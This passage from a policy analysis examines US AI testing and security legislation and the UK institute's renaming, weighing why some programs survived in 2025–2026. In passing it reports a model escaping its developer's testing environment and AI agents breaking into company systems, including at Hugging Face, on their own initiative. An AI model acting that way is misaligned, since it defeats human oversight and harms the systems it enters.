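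All the duties would be binding and would increase with a company's size. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels, each including the duties of the levels above it in the table.

| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents |
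| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model's development or use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the company could challenge either in a hearing and then in court. No other part of the government could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If this had been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had a proper procedure for acting on its worries about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, and perhaps less freedom to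 use export controls instead.

Sponsors gave different reasons for backing the bill in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte wanted clear rules and continued American leadership. Republican Scott Franklin liked the exemption for smaller companies, and Democrat Scott Peters wanted to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Only Republican Erin Houchin mentioned adversaries, and she was more worried about a model that had just escaped its developer's testing environment. In December 2024, three of the Romney bill's five sponsors had named adversaries in their statements. These are small numbers, but they suggest that by July 2026 some members no longer needed to cite foreign adversaries to justify rules for American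 developers.

By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it had not moved past committee. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam had pressed for a committee vote in September and, after the break-in at Hugging Face, for new language on keeping models contained.

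### Compulsory review by the NSA

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would make the voluntary process in Trump's June order mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The government-technology site MeriTalk reports that the reviews would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's account does not mention nuclear weapons.

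The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, as under Trump's order, and could take 30 more. A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, which partly addresses the industry's fear of endless reviews. Gottheimer argued that outside testing organizations could help developers but lacked the staff and security clearances to replace the government.

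The bill adds biological, chemical and radiological weapons to an order that had covered only hacking, but it doesn't cover loss of control. Gottheimer's separate Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write security standards for organizations that use AI agents. He had also introduced a bill with another New York Republican, Nick LaLota, to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, though not all his AI bills were framed around foreign adversaries.

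### Where the parties agree

The table compares the five main bills on testing and oversight. Only the AI Security and Innovation Act had a committee vote.

| Bill | Sponsors by party | Risks named | Effect on developers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | 2 Republicans, 2 Democrats, 1 independent | CBRN and cyber | Binding; government could forbid release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
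| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Loss of control, scheming, weaponization, infrastructure, civil liberties, competition, jobs | Binding tests, but no pass mark | In committee, June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act, June 2026 | Republican sponsor; 5 Republican and 2 Democratic co-sponsors | CBRN and cyber | Voluntary | Approved by committee 29–0 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats at introduction | CBRN and cyber weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, evading control | Binding, with emergency orders | In committee; under revision in November 2026 |
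| American AI Security Act, November 2026 | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological | Binding review | Sent to two committees, November 2026 |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers biological and chemical weapons only indirectly, but the other four bills name them, along with cyber risks. Even a Republican amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June put CBRN and cyber weapons first in its definition of AI security risk. So members of both parties agree on which misuse matters most, but disagree on whether companies should have to do anything about it.

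That November, House Republicans on the Homeland Security Committee introduced four bills on AI-driven cyber threats. ExecutiveGov names a Democratic co-sponsor for only one of them. The bills would help the cybersecurity agency CISA recruit experts, secure AI agents on government networks and investigate major attacks, though the investigators would have no power to regulate. Many Republicans preferred this approach, which spends government money on stronger defenses without restricting what AI developers release.

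State law is another source of division. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI rules, despite the wishes of much of the industry. That margin was far wider than could have been expected in any vote on testing models. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to meet the objection with a compromise that did not last long. The bill would override only new state duties on catastrophic risk, such as those in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI. States could still regulate how people use AI, including to protect against biased software.

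Polls are a poor guide to whether voters make the same distinction between security and other risks. The Future of Life Institute's survey of May 2026 found strong support for testing among Republican voters, but a result for one party can't show a consensus, and it doesn't compare concern about weapons with concern about bias or jobs. In a November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The question combined the two, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than bioweapons.

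Party leaders in Congress came closest to joint action on a different subject, chip sales to China. Members often attach other measures to the annual defense bill because it nearly always passes. In November 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's links with China, they circulated provisions from four chip export bills for inclusion in the 2027 defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding chip restrictions. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

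The final text was still unsettled on 1 December. Framing the issue around foreign adversaries clearly helped the legislation, but it worked against the administration, which had agreed a year earlier to let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to approved Chinese customers.

### The Democratic majorities of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Lau and colleagues put the majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. From January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, decide which bills get a vote and have the power to issue subpoenas. They have promised to investigate chip exports, the government's use of AI for surveillance and AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents.

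Present harms will probably get more attention. Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on workers' welfare and civil rights as well as frontier models and cybersecurity. Action on jobs already has some support from both parties. Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Mike Rounds have proposed a commission on how Congress could help workers as AI changes the labor market. A commission is a modest step compared with the power to stop a model's release.

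Some Democrats and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, want to go much further on loss of control. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new agency was in place. Democrat Ted Lieu plans a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain disasters. Hawley, a Republican, has joined Democrat Chris Murphy on a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking.

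The FRONTIER Act may be an early sign of what happens to the bipartisan center. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. These changes answer many Democratic objections, but Obernolte had not endorsed them.

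Trahan may not need his vote in the House, but the bill would need Republican votes in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join if every Democrat voted to do so. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, that would require all the Democrats plus 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

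Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran set up an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House in November, with more than two dozen members. The caucus gives both parties a place to negotiate, and its members plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

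## Which explanations fit the cases

The administration's documents record what officials kept and dropped, and some give a reason. The AI Action Plan, for example, justifies testing American models as a preview of what rivals will soon have. But when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the center in June 2025, he listed its duties without explaining why he was keeping an office that his predecessor had set up. The office's survival had been in doubt in February, when Fortune (2025) called it "effectively done for".

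Officials' motives must therefore mostly be inferred. One way to test a proposed motive is to ask what else should have happened if it were the real one. Six explanations imply different answers, and none fits every case.

### Support from both parties

Few politicians want to be blamed for cutting work on bioweapons risks, and a program with support in both parties is harder to close than one backed only by the party that just lost an election. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted by MacKenzie, gave roughly this explanation for the center's survival.

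The support he described existed before Trump returned to office. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported a month before the inauguration that the institute had "gained backers across the political divide", though people close to the incoming administration did not all agree. Three Republican senators had already helped lead a bill to write the institute into law.

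This explains the choice of risks well. Members of both parties named weapons and hacking in most of the main bills on testing, and the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to establish the center in law.

Concern about weapons does not explain the choice of measures well, because officials can evidently agree that a danger is serious without requiring anyone to act on it. If that concern protected programs, the requirement that large developers report their test results should have been among the parts of Biden's order most likely to survive. Trump ended it on his first day, and the Commerce Department did not replace it with a new survey, though it still had the power to send one. When Trump returned to the subject in June 2026, he again chose a voluntary process. Congress also broke up Homeland Security's weapons office, even though both parties supported its mission.

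### The Take It Down Act

Two weeks before Lutnick's announcement, Trump signed a law against a present harm. Such a law should have had little chance in 2025 if national security were the main source of agreement between the parties.

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI ("deepfakes"). Websites and social media companies must remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request and take steps to delete copies. Journal-News' *Trump signs a bill to make posting ‘revenge porn’ a federal crime* calls the law a "rare example" of federal rules for internet companies. It also reports that free speech advocates say the law is too broad and could lead to the censorship of legitimate images.

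Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act (Fortune, 2025). It passed the Senate by unanimous consent in February 2025 and the House by 409 to 2 on 28 April (The Washington Times, 2025). The White House's *President Trump Signs TAKE IT DOWN Act into Law* (2025), a collection of praise from members of Congress, quotes Democrat Debbie Dingell calling the act "a huge win for women and children". None of the five main bills on AI testing had reached a floor vote in either chamber by late 2026.

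So the parties could agree to put binding duties on companies over a harm that had nothing to do with national security. This harm differs from biased hiring software in several ways. Each case has an identifiable victim and usually a person who meant to do wrong. The subject wasn't associated with diversity programs, and First Lady Melania Trump lobbied for the bill on Capitol Hill in March. The duties also fall on the sites that carry the images, so the law doesn't interfere with a developer's decision to release a new model.

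A risk seems to have stayed on the agenda if Republicans did not see it as part of the other party's program. Weapons and hacking met that condition, and so did sexual deepfakes. Algorithmic discrimination did not, because Trump's officials treated it as part of DEI. This is an inference from a handful of cases, but it covers the Take It Down Act, which an explanation based on national security alone can't. Intent alone can't be the dividing line either, since a person who uses a chatbot to make a toxin also means to do wrong, and the administration still left the testing of chatbots voluntary.

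### Foreign rivals as the reason

Officials who disliked regulation could still defend a testing office if it helped American industry compete against China. On this account, framing China as an adversary gave Lutnick a reason his own side would accept for keeping the center. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, similarly describes the merging of economic and security goals "under the banner of the US-China AI arms race" as a critical asset for American AI firms, because it wins them government patronage.

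If this was the main reason, work directed at China should have done best, and in several cases it did. The center gained new duties to examine Chinese models, and it published reports on two of them in July 2026, after the administration told it to stop publishing its reviews.

Chip export policy is evidence against the explanation that officials put rivalry with China first. Phenomenal World (2025) describes an abrupt reversal of American controls on semiconductors in July 2025, which supporters of a hard line on China saw as conciliatory toward Beijing. In a letter to Lutnick, security experts and former officials of Trump's first administration called the move "a strategic misstep". The new rules on DNA screening don't fit the explanation either, because they concern American laboratories and would make sense even if the United States had no rivals.

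The order of events in 2025 raises another doubt. In late May, Axios reported on a draft press release that gave the center largely its old duties, including international work. The final version added duties concerning Chinese models. One source's account of a draft is weak evidence, but it suggests that officials first decided to keep the office and later settled on much of the language about adversaries.

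The same language could also be used to argue for doing less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create a "nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because a choice among reasonable policies starts to look like a question of national survival. It quotes Amazon's comment on the Action Plan that economic and security interests "are best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". In May 2026, David Sacks argued similarly against the draft order on frontier models, warning that reviews would hurt the country in its race with China. Because fear of China can justify either testing models or leaving them alone, it does not explain why officials chose one over the other.

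### Threats and exceptional measures

The argument about foreign rivals conflates the claim that officials called AI a threat with the claim that other people accepted unusual measures against it. Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, separates the two. They argued that an issue becomes a security issue when people successfully present it as one. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) compares terrorism with traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year but most societies accept as part of life.

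The process has three steps:

1. A person in authority declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", such as the state or the economy. The theory calls this a securitizing move.
2. A relevant audience accepts that the threat is real and that ordinary procedures can't deal with it. The audience may be the public or other members of the elite.
3. The government uses exceptional measures, such as secrecy or special powers, which people would otherwise reject.

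In securitization theory, an issue remains an ordinary political one if the audience doesn't accept the claim that it is a security threat, however alarming the speeches. Stritzel (2007) criticized the theory for internal tensions and vagueness. The vagueness matters here because the audience for AI policy could be voters, Congress or the few people with direct access to the president.

American officials often described AI as a security threat, but the evidence that anybody accepted exceptional measures in response is much weaker. Voluntary testing breaks no ordinary rule, so it could continue without that acceptance. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) places even Biden's reporting duty within "normal politics", since the pharmaceutical and aviation industries have similar requirements. Critics of the duty could answer that those industries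 don't report under a wartime law. But if the paper is right, the administration rejected a fairly ordinary rule in 2025 while describing the danger as a security threat.

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June 2026 came closest to an exceptional measure, but acceptance inside the government did not last. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access, and Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days.

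People inside the administration accepted exceptional secrecy more readily than exceptional power over companies, and the secrecy lasted longer. Officials classified the threshold for a covered frontier model, withheld the voluntary framework and stopped the center from publishing its reviews of American models.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that it is hard to convince people that AI is a security threat while developers work in the open, because they can compare the alarming language with products they know. The threat would be easier to assert if governments moved advanced development into classified programs. In 2026 American officials moved some testing out of public view but left development with the companies, so outsiders could still argue about the products but could not check the government's findings.

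Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also distinguish two ways of speaking about security. Officials who speak of threats name an enemy and demand urgent action, while those who speak of risks describe possible harms and recommend precautions. The two researchers coded 25 statements by government bodies, experts and the press. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which mentions China 696 times, militarization made up 10.67% of the codings and regulation 3.34%. In Biden's order, militarization made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%.

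Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspected that Trump's first administration had leaned toward the language of threats, but they had too few documents to be sure, and the government texts they cite all predate his second term. Later documents are mixed. Lutnick's statement repeatedly mentions adversaries, while the Action Plan's biosecurity section describes precautions and doesn't mention China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had used tighter DNA screening as an example of a measure that a country might adopt for its own security but that would also protect others. Trump's officials adopted such a measure in November 2026.

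Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, ask what happens after a government calls AI a threat. They mapped which words occur close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely tied to "robustness" in the American texts, "health" in the European Union's and "stability" in the Chinese. They argue that each government handles a new threat in its habitual way, which in the United States means assessing risks and leaving much to the market.

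Voluntary testing survived, which fits that argument. But education, employment, justice and health also rank high in the American results, and Guo and Zhang list Biden's order among their texts. Their map probably describes American habits before 2025 better than the choices Trump's officials made afterward. The position of words in a document also can't show why an official wrote it.

### Agencies and their staff

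Some of the testing may have survived because the people who did it carried on. NNSA and NSA had classified knowledge and reasons to study AI that did not depend on Biden's order. The center's scientists had built tests for hacking and biology, and stopping that work would have taken a deliberate decision.

The testing began with early access to new models, which Biden's officials negotiated in 2023 "chiefly for national security sensitive concerns", Rob Reich said in a talk on *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. Reich worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the TRAINS taskforce of security agencies continued to expand after the institute was renamed. Two people familiar with the renamed center told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing frontier models, as it had since the Biden years.

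Programs with long histories, permanent staff and a basis in law did not consistently outlast newer ones, so established offices do not seem to have been the main protection. NNSA did continue testing AI for nuclear risks, and the annual lists of agencies' AI systems survived partly because Congress had required them. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its advice on AI in hiring, and the Bureau of Industry and Security let its reporting rule lapse despite its experience with industry surveys. Being founded by Congress did not protect the weapons office at Homeland Security. The AI Safety Institute survived, although it was barely a year old and many of its staff were easy to dismiss.

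Existing staff and partners therefore explain why the center's tests changed so little after June 2025, but they explain less well why Lutnick let the center keep testing.

### What the developers asked for

A single tester that AI companies used voluntarily could tell them things they couldn't lawfully find out themselves, such as whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon was correct. It could also give them an alternative to separate demands from several agencies and fifty states.

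The companies had asked for such an office before Trump took over. Groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were pressing lawmakers in December 2024 to fund the institute and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government. The Senate Commerce Committee had earlier publicized a letter from more than 45 technology organizations supporting writing the institute into law. Without it, they wrote, "the US risks ceding leadership to other countries".

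Industry groups adapted quickly to the new administration. Their 10 March letter to Lutnick, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), asked that NIST continue to play "a vital role" in AI and pointed out that its work had begun in Trump's first term. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025) quotes an appeal for a "reshaped approach" that would align NIST with "security and economic imperatives". Less than three months after the letter, Lutnick gave the center duties in both fields. He may not have taken the idea from the letter, since Trump's January order already listed competitiveness and national security among its purposes.

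Developers' wishes explain the form of the surviving policy better than anything else does. If those wishes decided the matter, voluntary measures should have survived and compulsory ones should have ended, whatever their subject, and that is close to what happened. Biden's reporting requirement and export rule both ended. In 2026 Trump called off an order that some companies disliked and signed one that cut the government's maximum period of access from 90 days to 30.

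Industry lobbying may even help explain the slow revision of NIST's risk framework, a document about present harms. In February 2026, technology, banking, car and cable trade groups wrote to Lutnick asking him to leave the framework alone, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026). Their lobbyists feared that officials would remove parts they considered "woke", after businesses had spent time and money following the guidelines. NIST still hadn't finished its revision in late August. The letter may have slowed it, or NIST may just have been short of staff.

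Other events went against the industry. The government restricted Fable and Mythos over Anthropic's objections, and the center stopped publishing while OpenAI was calling for a stronger center. Developers also did not get one body to handle testing, because the June order gave important roles to the NSA and the Treasury. Developers also disagreed with each other. Anthropic wanted more disclosure than the administration would require, while others asked the White House to shorten the period of government access to 14 days.

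### The British renaming

Britain is the closest thing to a control case. It had a Labour government and no revoked executive order, yet it made a similar change before the United States did. On 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

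In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle argued that businesses would only use AI they could trust, so dealing with the risks would help the economy. He cited the institute's findings that in 2024 models had for the first time answered sets of chemistry and biology questions at the level of someone with a doctorate, and that testers had got around the safeguards of every model they examined. He also thought the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists and were not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

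In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said it had focused on security from the start. The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and on cyberattacks, and gained a criminal misuse team to work with the interior ministry on subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse.

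The UK government also kept loss of control on its agenda. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people who misuse them. Lutnick left that risk off his list just over three months later. A government can evidently organize its work around security and still study systems that escape control, so Lutnick could have used the word "security" without omitting that risk.

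The two countries also handled bias differently. Kyle's department said it would continue to deal with discrimination through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are safe and responsible to use. American officials withdrew guidance on bias from several agencies and told them to give some kinds of discrimination low priority. The US government narrowed its testing institute's work and retreated from civil rights at the same time, but these were separate decisions.

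Critics doubted that the British work would continue elsewhere. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from the 2023 mandate. The disagreement is much the same as the American one. The critics compared the new remit with the old one, while Kyle compared it with the staff's actual work.

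Some observers saw a simpler motive. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* suggested that the government was following the United States in putting innovation first, and linked the change to Britain's refusal that week to sign the Paris summit's text on open, inclusive and ethical AI. The timing makes that plausible, and Kyle praised American companies in his speech. None of his three documents mentions a wish to please Washington, but a minister would be unlikely to put that in writing.

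Britain can count as an independent test only if it wasn't following the American lead. In that case, explanations based on Trump's revocation or his hostility to DEI leave out something both countries shared, such as the rising capabilities Kyle described.

### Alarm at new capabilities

Officials may have paid more attention to dangerous abilities because the models acquired more of them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that nothing happens for a while, and "then capabilities increase, then some scary thing happens, or somebody gets spooked". He compared AI policy to the theory of "punctuated equilibria", in which long quiet periods alternate with sudden change.

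If he is right, new measures should follow advances or accidents and address the danger that caused the alarm, as they did in 2026. After Anthropic introduced Mythos, Trump signed an order on hacking that left out biological weapons. After AI agents broke into companies' systems, six companies promised that their models would not access other systems in unintended ways. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) used the word "safety" for the White House's new direction, less than a year after Lutnick removed the word from the center's name.

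Alarm over Mythos doesn't explain why the center was still there to respond, since Lutnick had given the center its new duties some ten months before Mythos appeared. Kyle's figures show that officials could already have worried about weapons and hacking in early 2025, and the Action Plan predicted new risks soon, but nothing in that period alarmed officials as Mythos later did.

The government's reaction also did not always match the size of the danger. In June 2026 it restricted Fable and Mythos over a technique that, according to Anthropic, gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. If the company was right, officials were responding more to Mythos's reputation than to a new ability.

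### The skeptical view

Official documents still list chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, but that would mean little if agencies did nothing about them. Transformer makes a moderate version of this criticism: in 2026 the center had been sidelined, though it was not under threat, and nobody in the government or the companies had a legal duty to act on its findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* describes the government's capacity as "insufficient" and proposes a much larger center with secure computing facilities and more specialists.

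The explanation that mainly the names survived fits the testing record poorly. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both fixed faults that government testers found. The new rules on DNA screening also bind, at least on paper, everyone with a federal life sciences grant.

The skeptics have a stronger case about particular risks and about the power to act on a bad result. The public record contains almost no tests for chemical or radiological weapons, and under the surviving framework no agency can require a developer to submit a model. Outsiders also can't judge most of the testing that continues. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute pointed out that only the companies taking part would see the White House's August 2026 framework. She said "we wouldn't know" if they were building or testing something dangerous.

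The skeptical view is about results, so it can be partly right whatever the officials' motives were. The other explanations also overlap. Support from both parties helps explain why officials chose these subjects, developers' wishes help explain why they chose voluntary measures, and alarm helps explain the timing in 2026. The table lists the cases and the evidence about motive.

| Explanation | What should have happened | Cases that fit | Cases that don't | Evidence about motive |
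|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support from both parties for national security | Measures against weapons and hacking survive | Testing of models; the 29–0 committee vote | Reporting duty; Homeland Security's weapons office | Carson's claim; Lutnick and the Action Plan did not give it as a reason |
| Adversary framing | Measures against China do best | Published reports on Chinese models | Looser chip controls; DNA screening | Stated in the Action Plan and in Lutnick's list of duties |
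| Existing agencies and expert staff | Work with an established office and legal basis continues | Nuclear testing; the center's methods | Advice on AI in hiring; Homeland Security's weapons office | Inferred from the continuity of the work |
| Developers' wish for a voluntary tester | Voluntary measures survive and compulsory ones fall | End of the reporting duty; shorter access period in the June 2026 order | Controls on Fable and Mythos; halt to publication | Requests on record; influence reported in May 2026 and inferred in 2025 |
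| Alarm at new capabilities | New measures follow advances or accidents | June 2026 order; September 2026 accord | Survival of the center in 2025 | The June order refers to new security considerations; the accord's motive is inferred |
| Mainly the names survived | Little testing, with few results | Chemical and radiological risks; no power to compel tests | More than 40 evaluations; repaired flaws | Concerns results rather than motives |

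The evidence about motive is strongest for May 2026. Trump told reporters why he had called off the signing, and several people described the phone calls that came before it. The accounts still differ on how much the companies, Sacks and the guest list each mattered. The evidence is weakest for the reporting duty, which the January documents do not name.

### Secrecy and civil rights

The security label may have had a drawback, whatever kept the testing going. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects that the label sidelines civil rights, and points to Trump's choice of an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official to lead AI policy. Toh also thinks leaving companies to police their own models weakens independent checks. He said decisions of such consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

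In the same article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology and civil rights nonprofit, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are also told to hire their own evaluators. The public has no good way to learn the answer under a purely security-based system.

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) distinguishes "safety", which covers general harm, including unintended faults, as in aviation, from "security", which usually implies an attacker. An official who starts from security will therefore look first for a person with bad intentions. Tenant-screening software that treats people unfairly has no human attacker behind it, and neither did the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents chose the attack themselves.

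Other critics worry about military use. The AI Now Institute objected that the British institute partnered with a defense laboratory as AI companies were moving into national security work, even though their models have weaknesses hackers could exploit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the language of AI safety has served military ends and lowered the standards governments set for dangerous systems. Both criticisms concern the government's own use of AI, which tests for criminal or terrorist misuse don't cover.

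The main reply is that a narrow testing office is better than none. When Britain renamed its institute, Brookings argued that a technical testing agency was urgently needed "under whatever name". Carson welcomed the American change for a similar reason. By the time Lutnick acted, DOGE had threatened the US institute with serious cuts, and an office that still spoke of fairness would have been an easier target. Nobody can know what would have happened to the US institute under its old name, but its staff kept working, and developers fixed faults as a result.

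This is a better answer to the charge about civil rights than to the one about secrecy. The institute's published tests had left out discrimination since 2024, so the security label did not end any such testing. But the label did give officials a respectable reason to withhold findings. Kyle used the same reason in Munich, where he said that Britain would share some test results with its allies but couldn't discuss them publicly. Still, the label did not make secrecy inevitable, because the center published its findings under it for a year before the administration stopped it from doing so.

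Toh's concern is more serious in the United States than it would be in Britain. Kyle could point to other programs in his department that dealt with bias. In Washington, the agencies that might have done this work had removed their advice or had orders to give the work low priority.
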